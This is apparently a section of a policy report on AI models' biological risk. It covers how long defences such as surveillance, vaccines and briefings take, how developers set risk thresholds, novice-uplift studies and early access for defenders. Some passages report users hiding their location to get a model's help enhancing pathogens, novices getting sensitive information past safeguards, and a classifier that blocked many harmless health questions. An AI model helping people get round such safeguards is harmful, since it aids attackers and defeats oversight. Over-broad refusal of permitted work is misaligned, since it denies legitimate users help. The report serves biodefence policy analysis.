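The table compares how long these defences take with three periods. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for about 14 days before the public did. The US government can have early access for at most 30 days under Executive Order 14409, and the traditional deadline for disclosing a software flaw is 90 days. The durations given for the defences are rough estimates, except where they refer to Covid-19 or to an official target.

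| Defence | Time needed | After 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief health, security and intelligence officials | Days | Finished | Finished | Finished |
| Raise alert levels in hospitals and laboratories | One to three weeks | Partly done | Finished | Finished |
| Buy existing tests and masks | Two to eight weeks | Orders placed | First deliveries | Finished |
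| Design and distribute a test for a new pathogen | Seven weeks for Covid-19 in the United States | Design ready | Few laboratories have it | Finished |
| Expand wastewater or genetic surveillance | Several months to two years | Sites chosen | Contracts under way | First new sites |
| Develop a vaccine, official target | 100 days | In development | In development | Nearly ready |
| Develop a vaccine, fastest real case | 326 days for Covid-19 | In development | In development | Early trials at most |
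| Build a large stockpile of protective equipment | One to three years | Funding request | Funding request | First contracts |
| Clean the air in most public buildings | Many years | Portable filters ordered | Filters in some rooms | Building surveys |

Covid-19 tests were designed quickly but reached people slowly. Scientists in China published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization published a German laboratory's test for it two days later. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out kits with a faulty component in early February, and regulators did not let other laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. Most American laboratories therefore waited seven weeks after the genome's publication for a test they could use.

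Wastewater surveillance looks for traces of a pathogen in sewage, often before many people are ill enough to see a doctor. The CDC started a national system in September 2020, and 17 months later it had a little over 400 sites. Each site needs an agreement with the sewage plant, regular sampling and a laboratory with spare capacity. Most sites test for particular known pathogens. Finding an unknown one requires metagenomic sequencing, a more expensive method that reads all the genetic material in a sample.

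Even a small gain in detection time is valuable because infections grow exponentially. If they double every d days, responders who learn of an outbreak t days sooner face only

2^(−t/d)

times as many infections. With a doubling time of five days, detecting the outbreak 15 days sooner leaves an eighth as many. But the sampling sites have to exist already. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat Covid-19 as a stress test of America's monitoring systems and want new ones built for continuous readiness. Their title refers to the hope that an attacker who expects quick detection and recovery has less reason to attack.

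Respirators and clean air protect people from most airborne pathogens, so a government can buy the equipment without knowing which pathogen is coming, but it has to buy early. In March 2020 American officials said that the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators that a severe pandemic might require, and by then other countries were trying to buy them too. A school can buy portable air filters in a few weeks, but better ventilation usually has to wait for money and a planned renovation. A warning about one AI model could help a health department get funding, but the equipment would arrive long after the model's release.

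### Where the time goes in making a vaccine

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort, begun in 2021, to make tests, drugs and vaccines available within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The fastest vaccine so far is Pfizer and BioNTech's for Covid-19, which Britain authorised 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Moderna's vaccine took about two weeks longer, and its public milestones show which steps took the most time.

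| Moderna's vaccine | Date in 2020 | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Design finished | 13 January | 2 |
| First batch for trials | 7 February | 27 |
| First volunteer vaccinated | 16 March | 65 |
| Final large trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
| US authorisation | 18 December | 342 |

If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times as fast, the total time falls from T to

T × (1 − f + f/k)

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 342 days to go from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation in the US. Designing it took two of those days, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only two days. Most of the rest was spent manufacturing the vaccine and testing whether it was safe and effective. Researchers cannot speed up the large trial much, because they have to wait until enough volunteers catch the virus in daily life to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated.

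Meeting the 100-day target therefore depends mainly on work done before an outbreak. Developers can test prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses, agree on trial plans with regulators and keep factories ready, then adapt the prototype when a new virus appears. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) reviews progress during 2025. According to the accompanying announcement, *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, the target is not yet achievable in many areas, investment is falling, and research depends heavily on a few funders. In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Pfizer and Moderna had made so quickly.

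A vaccine that is ready on day 100 still has to reach people before it can protect anyone outside a trial. In late 2021, nearly a year after the first authorisations of COVID-19 vaccines, about half the world's people had received a first dose.

### Why a briefing may change little

A briefing is the only defence in the table that can reliably be finished within 14 days. Whether it leads to further action depends on what information the developer has to share.

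When a laboratory confirms a known pathogen, such as bird flu in a farm worker, health officials can tell doctors which symptoms to look for, send out the right test and check whether the stockpile holds a suitable vaccine. An AI developer can usually warn only that its model could make many people somewhat better at biology. The developer cannot name a pathogen, place, date or suspect, so officials can't tell hospitals what to look for.

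An invented example shows why it is hard to respond to a general increase in skill. Suppose that 50 people worldwide try to cause an outbreak each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% a year

If a new model doubles each person's chance, the annual figure rises to almost 10%. That is a serious increase, but the daily risk rises only from about one in 7,500 to one in 3,800, and a hospital cannot keep extra staff on call for years in response. The same doubling would justify spending much more on wastewater surveillance and respirators, which give protection every day. A developer's briefing to officials is therefore a better reason for a larger long-term budget than for a temporary alert, although most of those officials can order an alert more easily than they can change a budget.

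Developers also release new models every few weeks. If each release comes with a briefing on a slight improvement in biological skill, the officials will probably start sending junior staff to attend in their place.

### What a briefing can change

The best argument for briefings is that they can change decisions within days, even if the equipment comes later. CDC can check that its laboratories' test supplies are in date and that its emergency contacts still work there. A purchasing office can place a planned order early. DNA makers, and contract laboratories that carry out experiments for others, can temporarily vet new customers more closely.

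Police may benefit more from the time before release, because they look for people rather than pathogens. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude to help enhance pathogens or toxins. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use could have supported weapons development. A blocked user can turn to another model, so the developer also needs a police contact. If it has already briefed an FBI specialist on what the model can do, it can hand over a suspicious case the same day and spend less time explaining why the requests were dangerous.

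A briefing can also lead the developer to change its own plans. Government scientists may know from classified work whether a model's advice would succeed, but company staff often have no lawful way to find out. If these scientists discover that the safeguards miss something important, the developer can delay the release or block more requests.

Anthropic took 59 days to narrow the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model on 9 June with a classifier, an AI system that diverted almost all biology requests to a weaker model, including many harmless questions about health. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and tested it again. The new version, released on 7 August, diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic estimates that waiting for much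 better safeguards would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

A government that asked for stronger safeguards on day 20 of a 30-day review could therefore get a crude block by the release date, but probably not a precise one. A crude block would hinder doctors, students and legitimate researchers, but that seems acceptable for a couple of months, especially as they can still use the weaker model.

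Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. For example, a government and a developer could agree in advance that if testers confirm the model gives novices a certain level of help, the developer delays release until outside experts have tried and failed to get round the safeguards. Without such an agreement, they would have to negotiate the response in the same few weeks they had to carry it out.

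### Whom a developer could brief

The United States has no formal channel dedicated to early warning of AI models' biological capabilities. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber skills, so the closest thing to such a channel is CAISI's voluntary agreements, which are broader. CAISI also leads the TRAINS Taskforce. The health department's original representative on it was the National Institutes of Health, which funds research, rather than CDC or the office that runs the national stockpile.

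A developer could approach several bodies directly:

| Body | What it could do after a briefing | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Test the model and alert other agencies | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, mostly under voluntary agreements |
| Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories | Check biological advice against classified knowledge | Specialist scientists; both work with OpenAI |
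| CDC | Alert hospitals and laboratories, direct surveillance | Lost thousands of staff in 2025 |
| Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response | Buy supplies, fund vaccines and drugs | Runs the stockpile, but the health department cut its mRNA projects |
| FBI | Investigate suspicious users and orders | Has weapons specialists in its field offices |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Judge whether hostile groups want the capability | Announced in 2025 that it would fold its biosecurity centre into other offices |
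| White House pandemic office | Coordinate the others | Congress created it in 2022; almost unstaffed in 2025 |

CAISI and a national laboratory would be the sensible ones to call first, since their scientists can test the developer's claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Los Alamos among the organisations it has worked with on biosecurity. But no public rule sets out when CAISI should then bring in CDC or the FBI, and the White House office that should settle such questions is the weakest in the table. The Super Intelligence Force, whose planned report on AI risks covers biosecurity, could recommend a lead agency. Choosing one would take almost no resources and could save days in an emergency.

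On 24 October the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen Britain's defences, backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. An American developer may need to contact such foreign bodies itself, because the United States' departure from the World Health Organization in January 2026 weakened the usual route from American health officials to those of other countries.

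### How developers judge biological risk

Officials can act on a briefing only if the developer has measured something they can interpret. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to a model for the first time, with Claude Opus 4. These protections were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological and similar weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional". Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could give this much help, but it could no longer rule it out.

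Part of its evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for the internet-only group. The trial measured written plans, which are much easier to produce than a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had run such a trial.

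OpenAI said in June 2025 that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which its own rules required stronger safeguards. It planned to meet government researchers and non-profit groups in July to discuss biodefence. That same month it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High, with those safeguards in place. The June announcement gave other organisations several weeks of general warning, but not access to the model.

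Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds the company now uses. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic has placed its Mythos models above the first threshold and below the second. In June, it said this judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and it thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

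For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic tested whether teams could do advanced research quickly. One task concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Participants had 16 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

- Graders thought the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model. The corresponding figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.
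- Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it.
- No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model was good at literature reviews and data analysis but often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that the model does not reach CB-2. But he objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would have counted as reaching it, and he doubts that this method will catch a dangerous model in advance. His first objection also matters for briefings, because CDC cannot prepare a response to "CB-2" if it doesn't know what the developer would have to observe before declaring it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company also changed its threshold for new weapons during the year.

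Testing also takes time. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the company depends on trials with people, which are slower to repeat for each new model than automated tests. Automated tests can run overnight, but they measure what a model knows rather than what a person can do with the model.

Safeguards can fail for mundane reasons even after a developer has recognised the danger. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The article is about this gap in coverage, not any known misuse. Officials who receive a briefing should therefore ask which users the safeguards cover, as well as how well they work.

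### How much models help novices

Two studies published in February 2026 give the best public evidence, and their results look very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. Some novices had only the internet, and others could also use language models. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. About 90% of the novices with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from them despite the safeguards.

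*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together represent a standard procedure in virology. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use language models, and the other half had only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the whole procedure, compared with 6.6% of those without.

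People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, meaning that models got in the way, to 2.6. Such gains could add up. If success became 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent steps, it would become

1.4³ ≈ 2.7

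times as likely overall. The trial showed no sign of this, but only four or five people in each group finished, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

The studies are consistent with each other, because a model can explain a method well to someone who still contaminates the samples. Laboratory work depends on practice, and a novice may not notice the mistake that needs explaining. So in mid-2025, models made it much easier to find and understand information but only a little easier to do the laboratory work.

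That reassurance does not carry over to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable and can follow a long project by themselves. Researchers would have to run the laboratory trial again. The sessions alone took eight weeks, so even a team ready to start on the first day could not finish within the executive order's 30 days of access. Researchers could still get useful partial results by choosing one or two tasks and recruiting the participants in advance. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which suggests that developers are willing to pay for such work.

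### Early access for biological defenders

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and medicine, in April 2026. In May it began offering the model to selected developers of biological defences and to American and allied government teams. Lawrence Livermore is studying whether OpenAI's tools can help identify better candidates for medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes faster. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, plans to use it for the 100 Days Mission, including work on an Ebola outbreak then under way.

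A month later, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a longer programme on vaccines and drugs, early warning, diagnostics, better respirators and clean air. The plan excludes dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful, and acknowledges that progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and clinics. It contains commitments but no results. OpenAI asks to be judged by outcomes such as earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures.

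Biological defenders had to wait months longer than Anthropic's cyber partners for access. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme it was setting up with the US government. Most biologists were still limited to its weaker Opus models. By 9 November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Those accepted get a version with safeguards that allow more biological work than the public version's do.

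Unlike a launch delay, this kind of early access has no fixed end. Approved scientists keep their advantage until someone defeats the public version's safeguards or releases a comparable open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months in general ability, though the lag in biology may differ. If it were similar, scientists who first received a model in August, two months after Mythos 5's launch, would have lost half of their lead time. Four months is long enough to improve the software that analyses wastewater samples, but not to build many new sampling sites or complete a vaccine trial.

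AI can speed up some early research. In one test in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a model has 24 hours to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, a useful step towards drugs and diagnostic tests. Mythos 5.2 scores 85.1%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, without safeguards. On this task, at least, a biologist gains only a little from using Mythos 5.2 instead of the unrestricted Opus 5.5. Letting more biologists use the unrestricted Opus 5.5 might therefore help as much as giving a few of them Mythos 5.2.

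Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that much of the effort to speed up drug development concerns policy and operations more than scientific ability. Moderna's timetable supports that. When a new virus is related to one they already understand, scientists may need only days to design a vaccine, even without AI. A model would save more time where nobody has a good starting point, such as when finding an antibody against a poorly studied virus or choosing which prototype vaccines to prepare years before an outbreak.

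Detection is more promising when the head start is short, because a laboratory can install better software at existing sampling sites. A model could flag an unfamiliar sequence for a scientist to examine, or detect that several hospitals have reported similar unexplained illnesses. It could also raise so many false alarms that people stop investigating them.

None of the companies has yet published evidence that early access to its models sped up a vaccine or detected an outbreak sooner. Partners could test detection on past outbreaks. They could give a model stored wastewater data from the weeks before an outbreak, without revealing what followed, and count how many days before the official alert the model detected it. They would also need to include data from years without an outbreak to measure how often the model raises false alarms.
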